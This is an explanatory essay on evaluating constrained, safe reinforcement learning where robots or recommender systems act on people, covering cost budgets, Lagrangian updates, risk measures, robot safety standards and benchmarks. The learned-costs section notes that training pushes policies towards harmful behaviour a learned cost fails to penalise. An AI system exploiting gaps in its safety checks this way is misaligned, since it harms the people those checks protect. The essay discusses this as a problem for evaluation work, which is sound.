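# Evaluating safe reinforcement learning under constraints when real people are involved

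## What is being tested, and why people make it hard

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards whatever has scored well. This method has produced champion-level Go players and controllers for complex robots, and researchers have proposed it for self-driving cars, surgical robots and power grids. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, which measures harm, and trains the system to score well while keeping harm within a limit. Checking whether it does so is fairly simple when the system runs alone in a simulator. When it acts on people or next to them, the result depends on how they behave, which nobody can specify in advance.

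For example, a robot arm might learn to hand tools to a worker at a bench. At each step, say ten times a second, the controller reads a *state*, which consists of the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the worker's hands, and the tool the worker has asked for. It then picks an *action*, a small movement of the motors. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. The *reward* might be one point each time the worker takes the right tool. An *episode* is one bounded run, here a session of 1,000 steps, or a little under two minutes. Early in training, the policy is close to random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, illustrates the danger with a similar factory arm, which may flail about and hit whoever is working nearby.

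### Reward, cost and budget

A designer could simply subtract points for every hit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper behind that announcement, object that nobody can tell beforehand how many points to subtract. With too small a penalty the arm learns to put up with hits for the sake of speed; with too large a one it may learn nothing useful. They propose keeping harm out of the reward altogether and setting a limit on it. The standard mathematical form for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. With one kind of harm it reads:

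$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The function r gives the reward for that step, and c gives the *cost*, which in the simplest case is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The symbol 𝔼_π means the average over many episodes run under that policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less; Ray and colleagues leave it out of their tests and add up the rewards and costs over each episode. J_r and J_c are the average total reward and the average total cost, and d is the *cost budget*, the most cost the designer allows.

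Suppose the arm incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it moves above a set speed within 20 centimetres of the worker. A budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the figure Ray and colleagues chose for their simulated robots, allows an average of 25 such steps per episode. Because the budget applies to the average, 24 episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 600 would stay within it, at 24 per episode. The literature also uses *violation* both for a single unsafe event and for a total cost above the budget, so a claim of "no violations" may mean only that the cost stayed within the budget.

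The formula has no separate term for the worker, who is part of the environment. The worker's behavior is therefore covered by the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The Markov assumption is that the present state and action are all one needs for that prediction. A worker who is tired, or who remembers being hit yesterday, breaks this assumption unless the state includes the tiredness and the memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world results, counts this among the main obstacles to training robots for work with people.

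### How the penalty moves

Most of the methods an evaluator will meet are Lagrangian methods, or start from them. They put a penalty back into the reward but let the training process set its size. The policy learns to maximise r − λc, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. Every so often the method measures the average cost and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

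The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight λ changes. Say λ is 1.0, η is 0.02 and the budget is 25 unsafe steps per session. If the arm averages 40, λ rises by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 to 1.3, and the arm gains less from moving at unsafe speed. If the next batch of sessions averages 20, λ falls by 0.1 to 1.2. A policy that stays well under budget drives λ towards zero. Once λ reaches zero, training optimizes reward alone until unsafe steps exceed the budget again.

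While cost is above its limit, the penalty keeps rising, even if cost has already started to fall, so the penalty overshoots. It then stays too high for a while and drops too far, and cost goes over the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, described these oscillations and added terms that react to the size of the current excess and to how fast cost is growing. (PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative, a standard type of controller in engineering.) This reduced the oscillations in their tests but did not fully solve the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another update rule to reduce oscillation during training, and its experiments are also all in simulation.

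The better-behaved update rule does not always perform better. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the plain update with a PID version on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. In a task where a robot steers to goals past hazards, with a budget of 10, the plain update ended at an average cost of about 9 and the PID version at about 27. In a box-pushing task with a budget of 25, the plain update finished just over budget, while the PID version finished at about 20 and earned more reward. No rule did best throughout, and the ranking could change with the budget within a single task. A result at one budget is therefore weak evidence about another, which is a problem for anyone who plans to tighten the budget before letting people near the machine.

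### Three questions for an evaluation

"Is it safe?" can mean at least three things here, and a system can pass on one and fail on another.

To test whether the final policy is safe, the evaluator stops the learning, runs fresh episodes and compares the average cost with the budget. This is the natural test for a product that will not learn after release.

Another question is whether the learning itself was safe. This counts every unsafe event since the first step, including those caused by early policies that nobody will ever deploy. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field as requiring constraints to hold "during training and deployment". Ray and colleagues measure the final policy's reward and cost, and separately the cost rate, which is all cost during training divided by the number of steps. The separate measure matters because an oscillating Lagrangian run can end with a policy that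 meets the constraint after hundreds of episodes that exceeded it. Standard methods that neither store past experience nor build a model of the world will also expose a real worker to some harm during training because, as Ray and colleagues note, they must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

*Does either answer hold with new people?* A policy trained with one worker may have learned that worker's reach, pace and patience. *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) trained robot arms to keep table tennis rallies going with a human player, using one policy for each of five players, and then tested each policy with two people it had not trained with. Policies from the paper's method, which repeatedly refined a simulated player using data from the real one, kept about 70% of their performance on average. Policies transferred from simulation to the real table only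 once kept about 30%. The numbers are rough, since four of the five players helped write the paper, and they measure rally length, not harm. Still, performance fell by about 30% to 70% when only the person changed, which is a good reason not to assume that a safety result from one group of people applies to people in general.

### Bystander, partner, user

How hard the third question is depends on what the person is doing. The easiest case is a *bystander*, such as a colleague walking past the bench, who shares the space but not the task and mostly wants to get somewhere else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* finds that researchers can often write this behaviour into a simulator by hand, or train next to real pedestrians, and that robots that move through crowds have had real-world successes as a result. Crude protection can also work. OpenAI's announcement mentions a barrier around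 the arm, or a rule that shuts it down when anyone comes close, which is a simple safety layer (a mechanism outside the policy that overrides unsafe actions). Bystanders who do something rare, such as tripping or reaching across the bench for a dropped phone, remain difficult to handle.

A barrier doesn't help a worker who has to reach in for the tool. This worker is a *partner*, someone who must come within reach of the arm and who adapts to it while it adapts to them. Abeyruwan and colleagues needed recordings of people playing with a competent robot to simulate a partner, but they couldn't get a competent robot without a simulated partner. They began with people hitting balls across an empty table, then alternated between simulation and live play. With their one advanced player, the robot returned the ball fast and with topspin, the player answered even faster, and the robot then hit long.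 Their method did worse for this player than the simpler one, and they could not fully explain why. A test against a fixed script would not show either side adapting to the other. In the tool-handing case, a worker who comes to trust the arm might stop watching it and reach in earlier, making a speed that was safe last month unsafe.

The *user whose own state the policy changes* is harder still, because the harm may be internal, where no proximity sensor can detect it. The clearest case is a patient whose drug doses are chosen by a policy. In an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, each dose changes the patient's condition, and so the state from which the next decision starts. Ray and colleagues give the examples of a recommender system that exposes people to psychologically harmful content and a question-answering system that misleads them about a medical emergency. Such effects can build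 up over weeks, long after an episode has ended, and often the only evidence is what users choose to report. Stefan Riezler, writing about machine translation in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Heidelberg University, July 2019), argued that human feedback is sparse, ambiguous and sometimes misdirected, whereas game scores are plentiful and exact. One person can hold more than one of these roles. The worker at the bench is a partner during the handover, and is also a user whose state has been changed if the arm's pace wears them out by the afternoon.

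### Realism and prediction

Any test short of actual use is a substitute for it, and three kinds of validity describe how good a substitute it is. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which the people, tasks and setting of a test resemble those of actual use. A test of the arm has much more of it with machinists on a night shift than with students passing foam tools in a quiet laboratory. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which test scores forecast later results. The glossary *Measurement Terms* gives the example of a college admissions test, whose scores one can correlate with first-year grades. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames this as whether the score predicts performance in deployment. For the arm, one would rank several policies by their cost in the test and check whether near-misses on the shop floor give the same ranking. *Internal validity* concerns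 whether the test's own logic is sound, regardless of what happens outside it. If every worker tries the unconstrained policy first and the constrained one second, cost may fall only because the workers have practised. Abeyruwan and colleagues guarded against this by testing their policies late, in random order, without telling players which one they faced.

A realistic test does not always rank policies correctly. A lifelike one may rank them wrongly because the volunteers were on their best behaviour, while a crude one with a moving dummy may get the ranking right. Psychologists also dispute the term "ecological validity". Egon Brunswik coined it in the 1940s for a much narrower idea, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it comes from. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, call the popular version ill-formed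 and say that researchers use it to dismiss experiments without stating a criterion. They want researchers to specify the context they care about. Engineers have the same problem. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, looked at 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract and found that 81 either never used it in the body or left it undefined. Their larger complaint is that the term invites people to assume that realism produces validity, which nobody has shown. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, defends both the old use and the new one. The critics' practical advice is sound whether or not the term is kept. They advise researchers to report who the people were, what they did and where, and to treat the link to real use as a separate claim that needs its own data.

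### The 2019 argument about simulating people

Ray and colleagues observed that most successes of reinforcement learning came from simulators, where a system can try anything without consequences. They expected good simulators to be too hard to build for problems that centre on people, so training would shift into the real world, where trial and error can injure someone. They therefore argued that safety during learning should be a central research topic.

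The premise has held up well. Three years later, Abeyruwan and colleagues still called accurate simulation of human behaviour an open problem. They modelled a player as 16 numbers giving the range of balls a person hits, with no spin, fatigue or intention. Language models have since made simulated people far more fluent, but their behaviour still differs from that of real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike, more cooperative and less likely to push back when things went wrong. These differences were large enough to change how often the system under test succeeded.

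The forecast itself looks much weaker, at least for robots. Some have learned directly with a person. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), for example, a robot and a human learned a joint task with a tray in 30 minutes of real-world training and did about as well as two humans. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations. In 2024 the robotics survey reported that the most mature systems had typically trained in simulation and moved straight to the real machine, and that successful real-world learning was much rarer. Robots that physically collaborate with people were usually trained against a model of the human fitted to recorded data, probably because live training takes so much of a person's time and attention. In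 commercial software, according to Riezler, companies avoid experimenting on users because it means showing them worse outputs, and prefer to learn from logs of past interactions.

Researchers have mostly trained policies in simulators with approximate models of people. This protects real people from erratic early policies. But the first real worker to reach for a tool may also be the first real person the policy has encountered, and a low constraint cost during training, even if counted accurately, covers only simulated workers.

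## Turning harm to people into a measurable constraint

A cost budget protects people only from harms included in the cost function. Turning "don't hurt anyone" into a number requires five decisions: which hazards to count, what signal to use for each, how to add up the signal over time, how much to allow, and whose costs to include in the same sum. An evaluator has to check all five, because if any of them is wrong, a policy can meet its constraint exactly and still injure people.

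### From hazards to signals

For the tool-handing arm, the hazards might include striking the worker's hand, trapping it against the bench, cutting it with the tool, and exhausting the worker with too fast a pace. This list will be incomplete. ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for installing industrial robots (ISO, 2025), acknowledges that applications vary too widely for anyone to list every significant hazard. For example, an arm that moves small hot bolts is more dangerous than one that moves large boxes of paper tissues, though both jobs could be described as moving objects.

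The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. A cost function based on contact force could stay at zero while the blade cut someone.

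Each hazard therefore needs its own signal. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which a computer can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which need a checking function learned from data. A limit on speed near the worker's hand is explicit, while a limit on exhaustion is closer to implicit because no sensor on the arm measures exhaustion directly.

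Different kinds of harm should usually have separate cost signals. Ray and colleagues' formal framework allows any number of costs, each with its own limit, but their experiments combine them into a single cost of 1 for each unsafe step, whatever the source. That is a reasonable shortcut for a simulated robot among vases and pillars, but when people are involved, 20 near-misses and 5 blows get the same total as 5 near-misses and 20 blows.

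Perceived safety, or how safe a person feels, also needs a signal separate from the sensor readings and injury records used for measured safety. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot waiter. Some diners are at ease with it a foot or two away, while others want it to keep further off. A distance sensor can't show which diners are uneasy, because it gives the same reading for both. For the arm, an evaluator would ask the worker to rate how safe they felt after a block of handovers and give that rating its own limit. A good rating should not offset blows to the hand, especially as a worker can feel safest when they have stopped watching the arm.

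### Four ways to add up the cost

Let C be the total cost of one episode. Four forms of constraint cover most of what an evaluator will meet:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Expected total:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le d\\
\text{Chance constraint:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(C\ge k)\le \delta\\
\text{Conditional value at risk:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_{u}(C)\,du\le d\\
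\text{Per-step limit:}\quad & c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\ \text{ at every step } t
\end{aligned}
$$

The expected total is the average-cost budget from the standard formula. A chance constraint sets a maximum probability, δ, that an episode's cost reaches some level k. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes. It builds on the value at risk, VaR_u, the total cost that only a fraction u of episodes exceed. Kushwaha and colleagues use α for the size of the bad tail, while *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) calls α a confidence level, so a test report should state in words which share of episodes was averaged. A per-step limit caps the cost at each moment, regardless of the total.

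A steady policy for the arm moves too fast near the worker for 24 steps in every session. An erratic policy repeats the earlier pattern of 24 sessions with no unsafe steps and one with 600.

| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 24 | 24 |
| Chance of at least 1 unsafe step | 100% | 4% |
| Chance of at least 100 unsafe steps | 0% | 4% |
| Average of the worst 5% of sessions | 24 | 480 |
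| No unsafe step at any time | Fails | Fails |

The steady and erratic policies have the same expected total. Under a chance constraint, their ranking depends on k, the number of unsafe steps that counts as a violation. The erratic policy looks far better if k is 1 and worse if k is 100. Its CVaR is twenty times that of the steady policy.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) works out how several of these forms relate. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number at 0.01 guarantees a probability of at most 1%. Meeting that limit can require a probability far below 1%. If each collision lasts 50 steps, a policy that collides in 1% of sessions has an expected number of 0.5, and it would have to collide in only one session out of 5,000 to reach 0.01. An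 expected number of 25 does not limit the probability, which could be 100%.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also point out that the two forms are not equivalent, and they train directly on the probability that a robot stays in a safe set of states for the whole episode. They moved policies trained this way from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory bounds how far training can exceed the limit, up to estimation error, but they acknowledge that the practical version did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

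The form of the constraint also affects when protection starts. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms that limit total cost typically aim to be safe once learning has finished, while those that try to guarantee safety during learning typically use per-step limits. Stricter constraints usually reduce reward.

Bruises are minor and heal, so it is reasonable to limit the expected total per worker and cap the force at each step so that no single contact does worse damage. An average over sessions is a poor choice for rare injuries. A chance constraint fits if those injuries are about equally bad, such as broken fingers. CVaR fits better when severity varies widely, and Kushwaha and colleagues suggest it for medical treatments with rare but severe side effects. Both need enough sessions to include some bad ones, or a simulator that produces bad sessions realistically.

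Slow psychological harm fits none of the four if C covers only one session. Discounting makes this worse because, with γ at 0.99, a cost 1,000 steps ahead gets only about 0.00004 times the weight of an immediate one. C has to add up each person's costs over weeks. One workable version is a chance constraint on people instead of sessions, which allows at most 1% of users to worsen by more than a set amount on a distress questionnaire after eight weeks. This needs a comparison group, since some people would have got worse anyway.

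### Budgets from the robot standards

Designers can start from published specifications when setting numerical limits on physical contact. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes ways for people and robots to share a workspace, and ISO moved most of its requirements into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. DGUV, the German social accident insurance organisation, lists the specification's four modes as hand guiding, a safety-related stop, speed-and-separation monitoring, and power-and-force limiting. The last two are the easiest to turn into cost functions.

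Speed-and-separation monitoring is meant to prevent a moving arm from touching anyone. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows as that distance shrinks and stops below a minimum. The cost is 1 whenever the person is closer than the arm's current speed allows. Suppose a hand moves at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to detect it and stop. The hand covers 48 centimetres in that time, so a cost that starts only at 20 centimetres, as in the earlier arm example, would start too late.

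Power-and-force limiting allows a robot to touch people but limits how hard. According to DGUV, contact with the arm, its tool or the workpiece must stay within biomechanical limits on force and pressure, which lets the robot work without a fence. The cost function returns 1 whenever a contact exceeds the limit for the body part involved. How long the contact lasts also matters. In Control Design, Nelson Shea distinguishes clamping, which can seriously damage a trapped hand, from a passing bump, where people tolerate much more. ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery* divides contacts into five groups: two for impacts, two for sustained or trapping contact, and one for sliding.

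The tool-handing arm probably needs both modes. During the handover, the worker's hand has to come closer than any sensible stopping distance, so only a force limit can protect it. For the rest of the movement, separation is the better measure for testing, because an evaluator can record a breach even when nobody was close enough to get hurt.

Both modes set limits for each moment or each contact. These limits define an unsafe event, but they don't set a budget for how many to tolerate, such as 25 unsafe steps per session, and the natural choice is zero. Ray and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which further reduction makes the system no safer in any useful sense. That is plausible for pressure on the skin, but for broken fingers the saturation point is zero.

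These limits apply in a narrow setting. ISO (2025) excludes medical and healthcare uses, consumer products, and service robots the public can reach, and it assumes the people present are working adults. A hospital therefore cannot apply a force limit from ISO 10218-2 to a frail patient.

Even among healthy adults, the pressure that causes pain varies from person to person. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, pressed a small probe against 15 places on the bodies of 90 Korean men, each of whom pushed a button when pressure turned into pain. They explain that ISO/TS 15066 uses pain as its criterion because pain comes before injury, good data on mild injury do not exist, and ethical rules limit the experiments that could supply them. On the palm, the average threshold was 97.8 newtons per square centimetre. Half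 the men felt pain at 91.6 or less, and one in twenty at 55.5 or less, so a limit set at the average would allow pressure that hurts more than half of them. Men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every site, and the study included no women.

### Whose costs go into one sum

A limit on the mean number of unsafe events per session can also hide differences between people. Suppose 1,000 people use a system once a day, and 20 of them have one unsafe event in every session while the other 980 never have any. The mean is 20/1,000 = 0.02 per session, which is within a limit of 0.025 even though the same 20 people are harmed every day.

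In a second system, every user has a 2% chance of an unsafe event in each session, so the mean is again 0.02. After 50 sessions, each user has had one event on average, while in the first system 20 people have had 50 each. But 2% of sessions are unsafe in both systems, so if the evaluator pools the sessions, each of the four forms gives the two systems the same result. For example, the average of the worst 5% of sessions is 0.4 in both.

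What separates them is a budget for each person:

$$\max_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,C\mid \text{person } i\,]\le d$$

The first system fails because its worst-off people average 1.0, which is 40 times the budget. The second passes because everyone averages 0.02.

A worst-group constraint limits the average harm in each group, such as workers with a short reach, instead of the harm to each person. If all 20 harmed people belong to one group of 100, that group averages 0.2, eight times the budget, and the system fails. If they are spread evenly over ten groups of 100, every group averages 0.02 and the system passes. Group budgets therefore work only when the evaluator has correctly guessed what puts people at risk.

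*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes the CVaR separately for each starting state and then averages the results, which is at least as strict as averaging the outcomes first but still not strict enough here. If each starting state stands for a person, the 20 harmed users each have a CVaR of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.02 and the system passes again.

Per-person budgets need a lot of data. If each of the second system's 1,000 users has ten sessions, about 183 of them will have at least one event by chance. Their observed rate will be 0.1 or more, even though their true rate is 0.02. A study with one session per participant cannot tell the two systems apart. A compromise is to limit the share of people whose own average may exceed the budget. The first system fails if that limit is 1% and passes if it is 5%, but someone must then justify leaving up to 50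 in every 1,000 people unprotected.

### Costs learned from people

Sometimes people can recognise unsafe behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) learn the constraint from labels that mark a whole stretch of behaviour as safe or unsafe, without identifying which step was at fault. Their model, TraCeS, gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the whole stretch is safe. A factor of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a low factor marks a step that made the stretch less likely to be safe. They then train the policy with a Lagrangian method, aiming for at least 90% safe episodes.

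On 12 simulated tasks, the resulting policies kept their average cost within the true budget, which the model never saw. They usually earned somewhat less reward than a method that knew the true cost, about a fifth less on one running task. A simpler model that estimated the cost and the budget as separate numbers did much worse, averaging a cost of 284 against a budget of 25 on a hopping task. Labels alone cannot determine both numbers, because adding the same amount to the total cost and the budget fits the labels equally well.

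A script, rather than people, produced all the labels by applying the true cost and budget, so they were consistent and unaffected by fatigue. On eight of the tasks, the model needed roughly 2,700 to 5,800 labelled stretches during training, in addition to those it had learned from beforehand. If each stretch were a full session with the tool-handing arm, a person would need 111 hours to watch 4,000 of them.

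Xie and colleagues require less input from people and did test their method with them. Their robot uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. A person who sees the robot heading for trouble nudges it in a better direction, and the method uses only the direction of the nudge. Each nudge rules out some of the remaining candidate constraints. In user studies with two simulation games and a real robot arm pouring water, robots learned constraints from tens of corrections. The method can also detect when no constraint of the assumed form fits what the person wants.

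That warning won't always appear when the designer has left out a feature. The constraint is a weighted sum of features that the designer picks, in practice by trial and error, and the warning appears only when someone makes a correction that no choice of weights can explain. If nobody makes a correction about hot tools during the session, heat will be missing from the constraint and there will be no warning.

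Testing a learned cost for missed hazards should therefore start from a list of hazards compiled without using the labels, such as one drawn from the workplace risk assessment. For each hazard, the evaluator stages examples with a dummy, keeps them out of training, and reports the share that the learned cost fails to flag. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed hazards when unsafe episodes are rare. Low and Kumar's model reached about 95% accuracy before policy training began, but where only 2% of episodes are unsafe, a model that labels every episode safe is 98% accurate.

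A second check must come after the policy is trained, because training pushes the policy towards harmful behaviour that the learned cost fails to penalise. People should label a fresh sample of episodes that earned high reward at low learned cost, and the evaluator should compare those episodes with an independent record such as force readings or near-miss reports. A third check is to leave one type of hazard out of the labels, retrain, and see whether the model still flags it. If it doesn't, the labels have to cover every hazard that matters.

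### The specification objection

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only moves the problem, because a cost is also hard to specify, and a badly specified cost produces unsafe behaviour just as a badly specified reward does. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques that learn rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to carry from one task to another. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling the next, but the same cost for striking a human applies to both tasks.

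The objection is right about omissions. A budget can't limit a hazard that has no signal, and the 20 users harmed every day show that even a correct signal can be added to the wrong total. The first part of the reply has some support, since Low and Kumar learned usable costs from labels, though only from perfect ones. The conjecture about transfer is weaker than it sounds. The rule "Do not strike a human" carries over between tasks, but the force at which a touch becomes a strike differs between them, as the knife and the hot bolt show.

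A constraint states a requirement that people can inspect before training starts. A safety engineer who knows nothing about the learning algorithm can dispute "no contact above this pressure on the palm", or ask whose palm the limit was based on, but can't question a penalty weight of 1.3 in the same way.

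## Choosing a benchmark environment

A benchmark environment is a simulated world where policies train, with a set task, reward and cost. Research groups share these environments to compare results. One reason for using simulation is that the methods need so much practice. In a benchmark from June 2026, each policy trains for 500 million steps. At ten steps a second, the tool-handing arm would need 579 days of non-stop work to complete that many, with somebody at the bench throughout.

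The most widely used benchmark environments for safe reinforcement learning contain no people. Others use a stand-in for a person, anything from a recording to a set of equations, and the choice of stand-in limits what evaluators can conclude from a good score.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, puts a robot in a cluttered arena. The robot is Point, which turns and slides on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. Its task is to reach a series of marked spots, press whichever button is lit, or push a box to a target. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is there for debugging. Level 1 adds sparse unsafe objects and Level 2 adds dense ones, for a total of 18 constrained environments.

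Five kinds of object in Safety Gym can produce a cost. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should stay out of, vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and buttons produce a cost when the robot presses a wrong one. Gremlins are fast-moving objects that the robot must avoid. They are the closest thing to a person in Safety Gym, and they appear only in the button tasks. The robot detects all of these with a simulated distance sensor that has a separate channel for each kind of object, so it never has to work out which kind it has detected, whereas a real arm would have to tell a hand from a glove lying on the bench.

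*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting it to its physics engine lost support. It added two robots, speed-limit tasks, more realistic camera input, tasks in which several learners each control part of one body, and a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball, but it did not add people. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that human-centred constraints are paramount when people work with AI, that their suite does not fully include them, and that its results may transfer poorly to complex real applications.

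### CRAX

Both suites are slow because they simulate on ordinary processors. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On three tasks shared by Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps a second and CRAX at 340,000 to about a million, which is 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium is still faster when only a few copies of the environment run at once. The full set of CRAX experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

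CRAX has eight tasks. In three of them, a rolling robot reaches goals, pushes a block or circles a point while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a humanoid moves forward under a speed limit or a low ceiling, a two-legged walker steps around bad patches of ground, a six-legged spider walks with some feet off the floor, and a two-jointed arm reaches for targets without crossing danger zones. Each task has three difficulty levels. The spider, for instance, must keep two feet up at level 1 and four at level 3.

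Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. They trained every method for 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting and a cost budget of 25 per episode. In the table, a win means the highest reward among the methods whose cost stayed below 25. There are eight tasks, each with three levels, so there are 24 possible wins.

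| Method | What it does about cost | Wins | Share of cases within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian penalty | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian penalty with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much budget is left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost exceeds the budget | 8 | 71% |
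| FOCOPS | Bounds cost while limiting the size of each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

No method dominated. P3O won most often but went over budget in 7 of the 24 cases, by at most 4 units. PPOLag stayed within budget in 23 cases but won only 2, because it usually gave up too much reward.

The right-hand column is easy to misread because a policy that does nothing is often within budget. The tool-handing arm, for example, would have no collisions if it stayed parked all day. On the spider task at level 3, five of the seven safe methods kept their cost below 2, but their rewards were between 0.0 and 0.1. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 15.6 there, at a cost of about 136. P3O's reward of 0.1 counts as one of its eight wins.

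All of these results come from policies that receive clean numerical inputs, such as joint angles and distances. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods small camera images instead, none of them, constrained or not, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even at level 1. On the other three, every method earned less reward with a camera mounted on the robot than with numerical inputs, and even less with an external camera. The constrained methods also stayed within budget less reliably. A robot arm that uses a camera to track a worker faces this harder problem, so an evaluator should check what inputs a policy received before crediting its score.

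### Environments with a stand-in for a person

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) is the closest match to the tool-handing arm. Its eight tasks include handing an object to a person and taking one back, and motion-capture recordings drive the simulated person's movements. A safety layer checks each of the arm's movements and slows or stops it before a possible collision. With the algorithms tested, reaching and pick-and-place were solvable, handing an object to a person left room for improvement, and taking one from a person was not solvable.

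*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, which does not simulate movement. A simulated human gives commands, some of them dangerous, and the robot decides whether to comply, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. The simulated human is a set of equations for trust and mood, fitted to people's ratings of short written scenarios.

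Care work needs touch, and *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot washing a person in bed. The person's soft tissue gives way and the joints move when pushed, with the response tuned against real pushes on a nursing manikin. The best controller completed 102 of 140 runs, but only 79 without touching the wrong part of the body or pressing harder than 35% of a published pain threshold. The simulated patient is entirely passive, so the benchmark doesn't test how a controller handles someone who flinches or grabs the robot's wrist. *Assistax* (2025), a suite of care tasks, has a more active patient, which can learn alongside the robot. It also includes generalising to unseen simulated people, with varying disabilities and preferences, as part of the problem. However, a patient trained to succeed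 at a shared task will probably be more cooperative than many real ones.

Ji and colleagues list MetaDrive, a 2022 driving simulator by Li, Peng and colleagues, among the newer safety environments. The people in it are other drivers, represented only by how their cars move.

| Environment | Source | What the robot does | What stands in for a human | How it records harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Ray and colleagues | Drives or walks to goals, presses buttons, pushes a box | Nothing; gremlins are the nearest equivalent | Cost of 1 per unsafe step |
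| Safety-Gymnasium | Ji and colleagues | The same, plus speed-limit and ball-catching tasks | Nothing; gremlins again | Separate cost |
| CRAX | Tomilin and colleagues | Moves, walks or reaches past hazards | Nothing | Separate cost, adjustable budget |
| Human-Robot Gym | Thumm and colleagues | Hands over, lifts and stacks objects | Replayed recordings of human movement | Contact signals; a safety layer intervenes |
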